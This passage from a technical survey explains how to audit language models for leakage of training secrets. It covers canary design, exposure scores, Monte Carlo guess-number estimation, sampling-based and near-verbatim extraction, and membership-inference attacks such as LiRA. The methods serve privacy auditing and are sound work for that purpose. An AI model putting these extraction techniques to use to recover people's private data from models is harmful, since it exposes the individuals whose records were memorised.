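Private training often involves other changes to the training setup, and these can reduce exposure by themselves. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, fine-tuned four small language models on vulnerability scans, which list the machines on a network and their security flaws. They planted 20 identifiers, such as network addresses and machine names, ten times each, and ranked each one against 100 similar values. Switching to the larger batches and lower-precision weights that usually accompany private training, without adding any privacy mechanism, cut mean exposure by 36% to 66%. The larger batches reduced the number of weight updates from about 2,400 to 300, and stopping ordinary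 training after 300 updates produced the same drop on average. Adding differential privacy to the setup with larger batches and lower-precision weights made no significant further difference.

An unleaked secret ranked among 101 candidates has a mean exposure of 1.40 bits. Kapelinski and Kreutz instead compare their models' mean exposures with a floor of about 1 bit, which is the median for an unleaked secret. Without any privacy mechanism, two of the four models had already fallen to chance level, Gemma 3 1B at 1.38 bits and VaultGemma 1B at 1.24. Differential privacy could therefore have lowered exposure only in the other two, Qwen3 1.7B at 2.83 bits and Llama 3.2 3B at 3.20.

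### How a canary's design changes its score

Developers often fine-tune an existing model by training it further on pairs of inputs and answers. In their October 2026 study at OpenAI, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that a canary's score then depends heavily on what the training input contains. The training answers always included the code, while the inputs contained the code in plain form, an encoded version, or "[redacted]" in its place. After training, they hid the code from the input in every case and ranked it against all 10,000 codes in the text experiments and against the 20,000-code sample in the screenshot experiments. The table gives median exposures.

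| Task and model | Code visible during training | Code hidden during training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 bits after 64 repetitions | 13.29 bits after 16 |
| Financial questions, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 bits after 512 | 13.29 bits after 32 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 bits after 128 | 14.29 bits after 4 |

If the code is in the input, the model can produce the right answer by copying it, without connecting it to the customer's name. Hiding the code leaves memorisation as the only way for the model to improve its answer.

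Encoded codes mostly fell in between. With the code in binary, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a median exposure of 6.58 bits after four repetitions. Results varied widely between models. After 128 repetitions, InternVL3-8B reached the maximum of 14.29 bits, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was at 2.71. For the most part, the models had not learned to decode. On an email-rewriting task, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gave the right code for all 64 binary strings from training, but for none of 256 new ones. They usually got the first digit of the new codes right, so they had learned part of the pattern.

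A tester therefore has to check how the real secrets appear. If customers type their order number and the reply repeats it, canaries with visible codes are the right model. If the reply adds a fact that isn't in the query, canaries with hidden codes are a closer match, and a test with visible ones would give false reassurance.

Exposure also rises with repetition, sometimes abruptly. With hidden codes, median exposure for GPT-OSS-20B on bank queries was 3.95 bits after 4 repetitions, 8.90 after 8 and 13.29 after 16. For Qwen3-14B on financial questions, it rose from 2.46 bits after 16 repetitions to the maximum after 32. Results also vary between runs of the same experiment. The 2.86 bits quoted earlier for 4 repetitions on bank queries was the lowest of three runs, and the other two gave 3.60 and 4.89.

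Timing can matter as much as repetition. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved all eight copies of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth on the email task, median exposure for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 3.26 to 6.80 bits, presumably because the model had less time to forget them. That experiment used a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Many developers reduce the learning rate during training, and this can reverse the effect. For GPT-OSS-20B with eight repetitions, early, middle and late canaries scored 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 bits at a constant rate, but 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32 bits at a falling one. The falling rate also started higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decline. A tester who adds canaries at the end of a run with a falling rate could find almost no leakage, even though the same canaries would have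 leaked badly earlier in training.

The most awkward result for testers concerns the other canaries in the run. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on emails with canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Those that appeared twice scored well above chance. When every canary in the run appeared only twice, they scored at chance. The same thing happened on other tasks:

- On financial questions, canaries with four repetitions had a median of 1.07 bits alone and 13.29 bits among more frequent ones (Qwen3-14B).
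- On bank queries, canaries with four repetitions went from 3.95 to 13.29 bits (GPT-OSS-20B).
- With screenshots, canaries that appeared just once went from 4.11 to 6.99 bits (Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

The mixed runs also had far more canary examples in total, 2,720 against 128 for the financial questions, which may explain part of the increase, but not all of it. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved 64 additional canaries from just after the ones under test to just before them. Exposure rose for 86% of the canaries under test, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. This may be because the model learns the format from the earlier canaries. But with 512 different additional canaries used once each, instead of 64 used eight times each, median exposure was only 1.16 bits, lower than the 1.91 bits with no additional canaries. That was a single run,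 and the cause is still unclear.

Mixing repetition counts in one training run saves money, and Carlini and colleagues suggest it, but it can make rare secrets look more exposed than they would be alone. Whether that is a mistake depends on the real data. A single door code among unrelated emails resembles a canary planted alone, while a customer's code in a database full of similar records may be closer to a canary in the mixed run.

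### Canaries that are easier to memorise

Developers who plant random canaries tend to report little memorisation, yet researchers keep extracting training data from large models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute this discrepancy to the canaries. Extraction recovers the data that a model memorised best, and random canaries may be very different from that data.

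Their own canaries each consisted of a passage from a set of conversations followed by a secret, usually a single token. They compared random tokens, tokens that were rare in the training data, pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, and new tokens added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else. They scored the canaries with membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the references, which means a canary is flagged if its exposure against the references is at least 6.64 bits. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the test flagged 4.2% of the canaries with random tokens and 49.6% of those with new tokens.

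Canaries with new tokens don't always do best. For Llama-3.2-1B, the test flagged only 28.2% of them, compared with 44.2% of the random canaries and 52.4% of the rare pairs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that canaries may also be too strange for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. A model that can change so little may fail to learn text that is too unlike what it already knows. They therefore had a language model write canaries that were odd but still recognisable as text, using a setting that makes it choose improbable words more often. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails with LoRA, these canaries leaked more strongly than earlier designs. The more weights LoRA could train, the odder the canaries that leaked most.

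It is also hard to predict which strings will be unusual to a model. Some of Kapelinski and Kreutz's canaries were network addresses reserved for use in documentation, which should stand out in a real scan. Others were realistic addresses and machine names. The realistic ones leaked more in three of the four models, for example 4.88 bits against 3.85 in Qwen3 1.7B. Their explanation is that documentation addresses were already in the models' original training data, so the models assigned them all similar probabilities, whereas a realistic machine name is a rare combination of tokens. The experiment used only 20 canaries, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

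### Exposure outside ordinary text

Some data has no natural space of random alternatives to rank a secret against. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next from the places they have already been. A random sequence of places is a poor reference, because nobody travels like that and any competent model will give it a low probability. So for each real journey in the training data, they collected at least 100 journeys by other people who moved in a similar pattern but in different places, and ranked the real one among them.

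In a simple model trained on phone records from Shenzhen, 67% of the real journeys ranked in the top tenth of their lists, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Training may not explain the whole difference, because Kouam and colleagues chose the most typical journey in each group for training, and a typical journey may be easier to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. Their lists ranged from 100 to 144,891 journeys, so the maximum exposure ranged from about 6.6 to 17.1 bits. To compare people, they divided each rank by the length of its list.

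They then planted a conventional canary, a sequence of random places, and ranked it against 10,000 others. Across seven models, the canary's exposure did not correspond to how well the models had memorised real journeys. Its exposure was near the bottom of the range for real people in one model and well above that of most real people in two others. Each score came from a single canary, so luck may explain some of the mismatch. Learning a sequence of random places is also very different from learning a real routine, and in the Shenzhen data the people with the most regular habits were the most exposed.

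### What a low score allows a tester to say

Suppose a bank plants 64 random codes, repeats each four times, and finds a median exposure of 1.0 bits. It can conclude that this training run did not make random codes in this format noticeably easier to guess when they were repeated four times, placed at these positions in the training data and tested with this prompt. The size of leak the test could miss depends on the number of planted codes. To conclude the same about its customers' codes, the bank must also argue that they are no easier to memorise than the planted ones.

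The bank can check part of that argument against its data. A customer who has written sixteen times may have left sixteen copies of the same code, and sixteen copies were enough for full exposure in the bank-query experiment. The bank can count the copies, remove the duplicates or plant canaries repeated as many times. It can also check where in training the real records appear, and whether the code is in the query, the reply or both. A low score is more persuasive if the bank included canaries designed to be easy to memorize, because real codes are then less likely to leak more than the canaries did.

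Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results don't calibrate the risk to real private records, and that different prompts might still recover a code that theirs missed. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in DNA data and applied three kinds of test to four models. The tests that exposed memorisation varied by model, so a low score on one test was not enough to rule out memorisation.

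If the bank knows some of the real codes in its data, it can rank those too, as Carlini and colleagues did with the Enron emails. A real code near the top of the list would be a reason to look further, regardless of where the canaries ranked.

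## Estimating guess numbers when the candidates cannot be listed

Ranking a secret against a random sample of references, as described earlier, fails when the secret is near the top of a very long list. If a million of the 2⁴³ alphanumeric codes rank above it, a sample of 20,000 has about one chance in 440 of containing any of them, so the secret nearly always ranks above the whole sample.

Password researchers have the same problem, because the strongest passwords in a leaked collection would take more guesses to reach than anyone can make. They solve it by sampling from the model itself, so the most probable strings turn up most often.

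### The Monte Carlo estimator

Dell’Amico and Filippone, in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, wanted to know how many guesses an attacker would need when trying passwords from most to least probable. Their method needs a model that can do two things: produce strings at random, each as often as its probability implies, and give the probability of any chosen string. It has three steps:

1. Draw n strings from the model, allowing repeats.
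2. Keep the ones that are more probable than the secret.
3. Divide 1 by the probability of each string kept, add up the results, and divide the total by n.

estimated strings ahead of the secret = (1/n) × (sum of 1/p(x) over the sampled strings x with p(x) > p(secret))

Suppose the secret has a probability of 0.005 and four draws have probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The last is less probable than the secret, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it still counts as one of the four draws:

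(1/0.2 + 1/0.05 + 1/0.01) / 4 = (5 + 20 + 100) / 4 = 31.25

About 31 strings rank ahead of the secret, so its rank is about 32. Dividing by each string's probability corrects for uneven sampling. A string with a probability of 0.01 turns up in one draw out of a hundred on average, so each appearance counts as a hundred.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. To see why, take a single draw and let A be the set of strings more probable than the secret. The draw lands on a string x in A with probability p(x) and then contributes 1/p(x), so the expected contribution is

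sum over x in A of p(x) × 1/p(x) = sum over x in A of 1 = the number of strings in A

An average of n such draws has the same expected value. The proof works for a list of any length, even an infinite one.

The standard error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of draws. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 1,249 codes ahead of 7302 has a probability of 0.0002. About a quarter of the draws then land on one of these codes, and each such draw adds 5,000 to the sum. The standard error is about 68 guesses with 1,000 draws, or 5% of the true guess number, and about 22 guesses with 10,000 draws.

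With real password models, Dell'Amico and Filippone found that 100 to 1,000 samples were enough to get the order of magnitude right, and that 100,000 reduced the error to around 1%. Estimates were less accurate for very improbable passwords, because a few rare strings with enormous weights determine the result. The researchers considered this acceptable for a password meter, since such passwords are strong either way. The tester draws the sample only once, sorts the sampled probabilities and keeps a running total of their inverses, and can then look up the estimate for any other secret almost instantly. The method can be used for passwords that would take 2⁸⁰ guesses, whereas an earlier team used 64 computers for several days to simulate about 2⁴⁵.

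If a secret is fairly probable, a tester can find its exact rank without sampling, by listing every string that is more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 1/p strings can be more probable than a secret with probability p. Adding a token to a string never raises its probability, so the tester can build strings token by token and drop each one as soon as it is no more probable than the secret. For 7302, fewer than 5,900 partial strings would remain at each length. Dell'Amico and Filippone used a search like this to list every password with a probability above 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and their sampling estimates closely matched the exact ranks. For a secret with a probability of one in a trillion, the search would take far too long.

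A secret's probability is not a substitute for its rank, because the same probability can correspond to different ranks under different models. A password with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵ could be the first guess under one model and the thousandth under another. When Dell'Amico and Filippone compared four password models, the probabilities of passwords at the same rank differed by orders of magnitude between models. Further training of a language model can also reduce a secret's probability tenfold without changing its rank, because the model now spreads its output over more strings.

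### How the estimate goes wrong

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in nearly every run. Liu, Blocki and Bai constructed several models that show this in *Confident Monte Carlo*. In one of them, adapted here to a tester who draws 1,000 samples, 1,999 common strings share almost all the probability. The next 499,999 strings are rare, each with a probability of one in a billion, and the secret follows at rank 501,999. About 61% of the time, the samples include no rare string and the tester estimates a rank of about 2,000. About 30% of the time, they include exactly one, which adds a million to the estimate and makes it about twice the true rank. Otherwise they include more than one, and the estimate is even further off.

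In another of their models, each string is half as probable as the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A sample of 1,024 draws has only about one chance in a thousand of containing anything beyond the 20th string. Every string further down therefore gets the same estimate, often about 10 to 15, whether its true rank is 50 or 5,000. The estimate is correct on average only because a sample will, in extremely rare cases, include a very improbable string with a very large weight.

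A better formula would not solve this. Liu and colleagues altered the halving model by replacing the 41st to 80th strings with about a trillion strings of equal, tiny probability. The string that was 81st is then about 1.1 trillionth. A tester who draws a million samples has roughly one chance in a million of seeing any string that differs between the two models, so any method that only samples and scores strings will usually give the same estimate for both. Language models can have a similar distribution, with a few stock replies taking most of the probability and a vast number of unlikely ones sharing the rest.

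A guess-number curve built from such estimates can fail even more badly. Liu and colleagues describe a model with a large group of equally probable strings, followed by a second group that is almost never sampled. With 1,000 samples, the first group would have 999,999 strings and the second a million. Suppose that everyone's password is in the second group, at rank 1,000,002 or later. The sample almost certainly contains only strings from the first group, so every password gets an estimated guess number of 1,000,001. The curve therefore shows an attacker recovering 100% of the passwords with 1,000,001 guesses, when the true figure is 0%. No individual estimate is off by more than a factor of two, but together the errors bring every password within the attacker's limit.

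### Upper and lower bounds

Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a range that contains the true guess number with a chosen confidence. Their main bounds use the fact that no sampled string can contribute more than 1/q to the sum, where q is the secret's probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then gives

estimate − ε/q ≤ true number of strings ahead ≤ estimate + ε/q

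Each bound fails with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The upper bound also counts strings exactly as probable as the secret, in case the attacker tries those first. With their settings of n = 206,848 and ε = 0.005, the margin for the code 7302 would be about 29 guesses either way. For a secret with a probability of one in a billion, it would be five million guesses. That is small if the secret ranks 200 millionth, but it makes the lower bound useless if the secret ranks thousandth.

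For rare strings, they add a second lower bound based on Markov's inequality. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds three times the true value at most a third of the time. So they drew 186 separate samples of 5,120 strings each, took the median of the 186 estimates, and divided it by three. The result can exceed the true number only if at least half of the estimates are more than three times too high, which is very unlikely. There is no matching upper bound, because a sample can always miss a large group of improbable strings. A tester can therefore often show that guessing a rare secret takes at least a certain number of guesses, even when the upper limit is very loose.

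The ranges widen as the secret becomes less probable. For one password model, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ corresponded to between 190 million and 390 million guesses. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁹, the upper bound was more than 50 times the lower bound.

To bound a whole curve, Liu and colleagues chose 100 levels of probability. The share of test passwords above each level is easy to count, and the bounds give a range for the number of guesses needed to reach that level. On leaked passwords, the ordinary estimates were mostly reliable. For most budgets between 170,000 and 10²⁰ guesses, the bounds were less than five percentage points apart, and the ordinary curve was between them.

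Beyond that, one ordinary curve jumped to 100% of the test passwords at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ guesses, where the upper bound was 56%. The attack model was a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds passwords from patterns such as a word followed by digits. It gave about 43% of the test passwords a probability of zero, so an attacker using it would never find them. But the formula gives the same finite guess number to every password less probable than any in the sample, even if its probability is zero. A larger sample moved the jump to a higher guess number but did not remove it. A tester should therefore stop the curve where the sample runs out and report the remaining secrets as not reached.

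### Key ranks for cryptographic devices

Veyrat-Charvillon, Gérard and Standaert pointed out in *Security Evaluations Beyond Computing Power* that a laboratory testing for side-channel leakage could measure only devices weak enough to break. If it failed to find a key within 2⁴⁰ guesses, it could not tell whether the key would need 2⁴¹ or 2¹⁰⁰. They solved this by assuming that the evaluator knows the true key, as a tester knows a canary's code, and counting the keys ranked ahead of it without listing them.

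An attack on a 128-bit key typically produces a separate list of 256 probabilities for each of its 16 bytes. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues sorted each list from most to least probable. If one key is less probable than the true key, so is every key whose bytes are all at least as far down their lists, so one comparison can rule out many keys at once. They repeated such comparisons for keys both more and less probable than the true key. In a couple of seconds, this gave upper and lower limits on the true key's guess number that were within a factor of 4 to 1,000 of each other. They rejected standard Monte Carlo methods as too slow for keys of realistic size.

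*MCRank* (Camurati, Dell'Amico and Standaert, 2023) made sampling practical by drawing probable keys more often, as in the password method. It also estimated a margin of error from the spread of the sampled values. For a key ranked around 2¹⁰⁹, about 24,000 samples gave a range narrower than a quarter of a bit. This margin is easier to calculate than the bounds of Liu and colleagues, but it does not account for rare strings missing from the sample.

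MCRank can also adjust the sampling if nearly all the samples land on the same side of the true key. It raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This can make the sampling more even or less even without changing the order of the keys.

Hay and Oswald's *Key Rank Estimation Methods* later compared MCRank with path counting, which rounds the scores to whole numbers and counts all the combinations that score better than the true key. On 128-bit keys, path counting took about 0.01 seconds, while MCRank took about 0.05 seconds without its adjustment and about 20 seconds with it. In one setting with 2,048-bit keys and correlation scores in place of true probabilities, path counting gave a rank of about 2¹⁵⁰⁰, but unadjusted MCRank consistently returned 0 because none of its 50,000 samples ranked ahead of the true key.

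Path counting and block comparisons don't transfer well to language models, because they need the parts of a secret to have independent probabilities, and in a language model the probability of each digit depends on the digits before it. Camurati and colleagues dealt with a similar dependence in AES-256, an encryption standard with a 256-bit key, where an attacker can analyse the second half of the key only after guessing the first. Existing methods might have needed up to 2¹²⁸ separate analyses, one for each possible first half, while sampling needed only about one for each key drawn.

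For very long keys, Hay and Oswald also suggest the easier question of whether the true key is within the number of guesses an attacker can make. Testers of language models often need to know only this.

### What changes with a language model

A language model meets both requirements of the password method because it can sample strings and, if its token scores are available, compute the probability of any string.

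A password model has one list of probabilities for everyone, so a single sample works for every password, but a language model's probabilities change with the prompt. If each customer's code follows that customer's name, the tester needs a new sample for each customer. Dell'Amico and Filippone advise checking a password against several attack models and reporting the lowest guess number, and a tester can do the same with several prompts. An attacker who doesn't know which of five prompts works best can take one guess from each prompt's list in turn and find the secret within five times the lowest guess number.

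Many samples will not be candidates. After "Four-digit code:", a model might write "please contact support". An attacker at a keypad would skip that, so it shouldn't count as a guess. When Dell'Amico and Filippone studied websites with password rules, they counted only the sampled strings that obeyed the rules, but still divided by the total number of draws. If the model rarely writes a code, this method wastes nearly every sample. The tester can instead allow only digits at each step. The sampling probability r(x) then differs from the model's own probability p(x), so the tester uses p(x) to decide which strings are ahead of the secret and 1/r(x) to weight them. The proof still works if every candidate ahead of the secret has some chance of being drawn, because r(x) cancels in the same way. The same correction allows sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens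 more common. If the tester ranked strings by r(x) instead, a temperature change could alter the order of whole strings, because the probabilities are rescaled separately at each step.

The same secret may also appear in several forms. "7302", "7 3 0 2" and "seven three zero two" are three strings but the same guess at a keypad. If 3,000 strings rank ahead of the secret and each candidate among them appears in three forms, the secret is about 1,000 guesses away. It is best to add up the probabilities of all the forms of each candidate and rank the totals. Using a single format is easier, but it can understate the leak if the model learned the secret in another format.

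Even a single written form can be split into tokens in different ways. "7302" might be one token, two tokens of two digits each, or four single digits. A tester normally scores the standard split, but a model generating text can produce any of them. If the tester counts each split as a separate string, the same code can appear on the list more than once. The tester can avoid this by discarding samples with non-standard splits, while again counting them in the number of draws.

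Finally, many systems choose only from the 40 or so most probable tokens at each step, a method called top-k sampling. Such a system never produces a string containing a token ranked below the cut-off, so the estimator can't count that string even if it is more probable overall than the secret. The estimated guess number will therefore be too low for an attacker who sorts by the full scores. To estimate that attacker's guess number, the tester should sample without the cut-off.

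### An attacker who samples instead of sorting

An attacker who sees only the model's text can still send the same prompt many times. Hayes and colleagues call a training example (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts, each prompted with the beginning of the example, produce the exact remainder at least once with probability at least p.

The calculation needs only the generation probability, p_z. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The attacker therefore needs

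1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by log(1 − p_z) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

In the example described earlier, where greedy decoding failed, each sampled attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, which means about 6 attempts on average. For a 95% chance of success,

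n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.838 = 16.95

so 17 attempts are enough. When p_z is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p_z attempts, which for the code 7302 is roughly 17,500.

The tester can calculate p_z without making these attempts. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the known secret, and p_z is the product of these probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this formula against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

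They then measured how much greedy decoding misses, using 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models. Given the first 50 tokens of each email, the model had to produce the next 50 exactly. From the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, while sampling could eventually extract 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The sampling figures stop rising because top-k sampling gives the remaining emails a probability of zero. Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but for any given number of attempts and chance of success, sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

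The greedy extraction rate can overstate leakage to an attacker with very few attempts. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of extraction matched the greedy rate of 1.3%. For a 99.9% chance, the attacker would need more than 169 attempts. A service that limits users to a handful of attempts may therefore leak less than a greedy test suggests.

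With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. Only 0.3% of them had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts per email, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Short secrets are easy to produce by luck, unlike sequences of fifty tokens, so a tester needs matched controls to decide what generation probability counts as evidence of leakage.

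### Near-verbatim extraction

An exact match is often too strict a test, because a leaked address is just as harmful with a comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* defines near-verbatim risk as the total probability of all outputs within a small edit distance of the target, where each inserted, deleted or replaced token counts as one edit.

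There are far too many such outputs to score individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token target, replacing up to two tokens already gives more than a trillion. Repeated sampling is simple but requires many samples. If the total probability is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match. If it is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000.

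The paper's alternative is a modified beam search, which extends a small set of partial outputs at each step and keeps the 20 most probable. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the final outputs that are close enough to the target. The total can't exceed the true risk, because it leaves out some valid outputs and never counts one twice. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, its total was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

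The difference was large for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The probabilistic tests counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% or more |

With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the threshold only when edits were allowed, and 1,289 of those had an exact-match probability of zero under top-k sampling. One passage would have shown no risk in an exact-match test, but a version that differed only by a space after a dash had a probability of 0.777.

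For a code or a card number, the tester has to choose the permitted edits more carefully, because a missing space leaves the secret intact but a wrong digit makes the first try fail. An output with one wrong digit can still help an attacker who knows it is nearly right, because only 36 four-digit codes differ from it in exactly one place.

### Why rank and generation probability disagree

Suppose a model gives one four-digit code a probability of 0.0002 and each of the others about 0.0001. That code ranks first, so its exposure is 13.29 bits, the maximum. An attacker who sorts the candidates by probability needs one guess, but one who samples from the model needs 5,000 attempts on average, because the model outputs a different code 99.98% of the time.

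| Secret | Rank | Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code slightly ahead of the rest | 1 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |
| The code 7302 | 1,250 | 0.017% | about 17,500 |
| One of 2⁴³ codes, a million times as probable as chance | 1 | 0.00001% | about 26 million |
| The 50-token passage above | 6 or better | 16.2% | 17 |

The first two codes are almost equally hard to sample, although one is found on the first guess from the sorted list and the other on the 1,250th. The table's entry for the long code is based on the assumption that no other candidate is as probable.

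A secret with a high generation probability must also have a good rank, because at most 1/p strings can have a probability of p or more. For example, a passage that appears in 16.2% of attempts can't rank lower than sixth. But a good rank guarantees almost nothing about generation probability, especially when the secret is long. To reach a total probability of 0.001, a 50-token passage needs a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

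Unlike generation probability, rank also depends on the candidate set. Suppose a model refuses to give out a code 99.9% of the time, and writes the true code in half of the remaining cases. Someone sampling from it would need about 2,000 attempts on average. Someone who scores only the 10,000 possible codes would find the true one ranked first, because the refusals aren't candidates.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this gap in Llama 3.1 70B. The paper compares books in the model's training data with later books by the same authors, to find out how probable a passage could be without memorisation. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But some of those passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹. Producing one with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a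 thousand attempts per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book exactly, or at least 18.7% allowing up to five token edits. The paper therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts.

That definition suits long passages, which few people would try to pick out from a list. For a short secret, a low generation probability is much less reassuring, because an attacker without scores can still estimate the ranking by sampling. In the first row of the table, half a million sampled codes would include the true one about 100 times and each of the others about 50 times. Sorting the codes by frequency would probably put the true one at or near the top. The attack would take half a million queries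 to the model but only a few tries at the keypad, so a keypad lockout alone would not stop it.

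## Using membership inference statistics to bound leakage

Counting guesses shows how far one kind of secret has leaked. Membership inference tests more broadly whether a given record was in the training data. Differential privacy connects the two through its privacy parameter, epsilon. A claimed epsilon implies a limit on how well any membership test can do, so a test that does better disproves the claim. A proved epsilon also limits how much the model can help anyone guess a secret.

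### The membership question

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model, then flips a coin to pick either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and says whether the record was in the training data. Most attacks compute a score and answer "member" if it passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

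For randomly drawn codes, the test's true and false positive rates trace out the guess-number curve. Suppose a test flags any code that ranks in the top 10 of 10,000. A code the model has never seen ranks that high 0.1% of the time, which is the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of trained codes that an attacker recovers within 10 guesses. That share is 1.1% under leak A, which fully exposes 1% of the codes, and 0.2% under leak B, which puts every code at random in the top half of the list.

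Researchers often summarise an attack by its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, or by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Leak A has an AUC of 0.505 and a best possible accuracy of 50.5%, while leak B has 0.75 and 75%. Both measures make leak A look negligible, even though it exposes some people completely. The AUC has the same weakness as the mean guess number because, for random codes, each can be calculated from the other.

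Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack on an image classifier. The attack flagged the images with the lowest error as members, and its accuracy was 60%. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest error were members. The attack was reliable only for the images with the highest error, as all of the top 1% were non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale.

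### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simple attack fails because some records are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by estimating the score to expect for each record.

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random subsets of similar data. Half of them should include the record and half should not.
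2. Ask each shadow model for p, the probability it gives to the record's correct answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Calculate the same value for the target model.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

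Suppose the target model's value is 2.5 and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the curves are centred on 2 for members and 0 for non-members, the ratio is about 20. For an easier record, with curves centred on 3 for members and 2 for non-members, the same value gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence for or against membership. An attack that uses one threshold for all records would treat these two alike.

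At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 8.4% of the members in an image classifier's training data, while the best earlier attack flagged 2.2% and the simple attack flagged none. Accuracy would have reversed the order of the other two attacks, since the best earlier attack scored 53.5% and the simple one 59.4%, with LiRA at 63.8%. On GPT-2, a small language model, LiRA flagged 1.4% of members.

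The drawback is the amount of compute required. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets, although the same set can be reused for every record. They also describe a version that takes less compute, which uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's value is unusually high for a non-member.

### Strong attacks on language models

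Most researchers can't afford to train even one extra copy of a large language model, so for years they used weaker attacks, which often did no better than chance. Nobody knew whether this was because the attacks were too weak or because the models had memorised too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training over 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack.

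LiRA did only modestly better than chance on models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size. Its AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The AUC rose with repetition, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten in one experiment. In another, a second pass raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744, but the attack did worse at very low false positive rates. Many individual predictions could also flip if the training data came in a different order.

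Fine-tuned models leak more. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B with and without differential privacy and attacked it with a method that needs only one shadow model. On data similar to the model's original training data, the average AUC was 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.78 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.64 at an epsilon of 0.1. When the attacker had only the original Pythia model for comparison, the two averages with differential privacy fell to 0.55 and 0.51.

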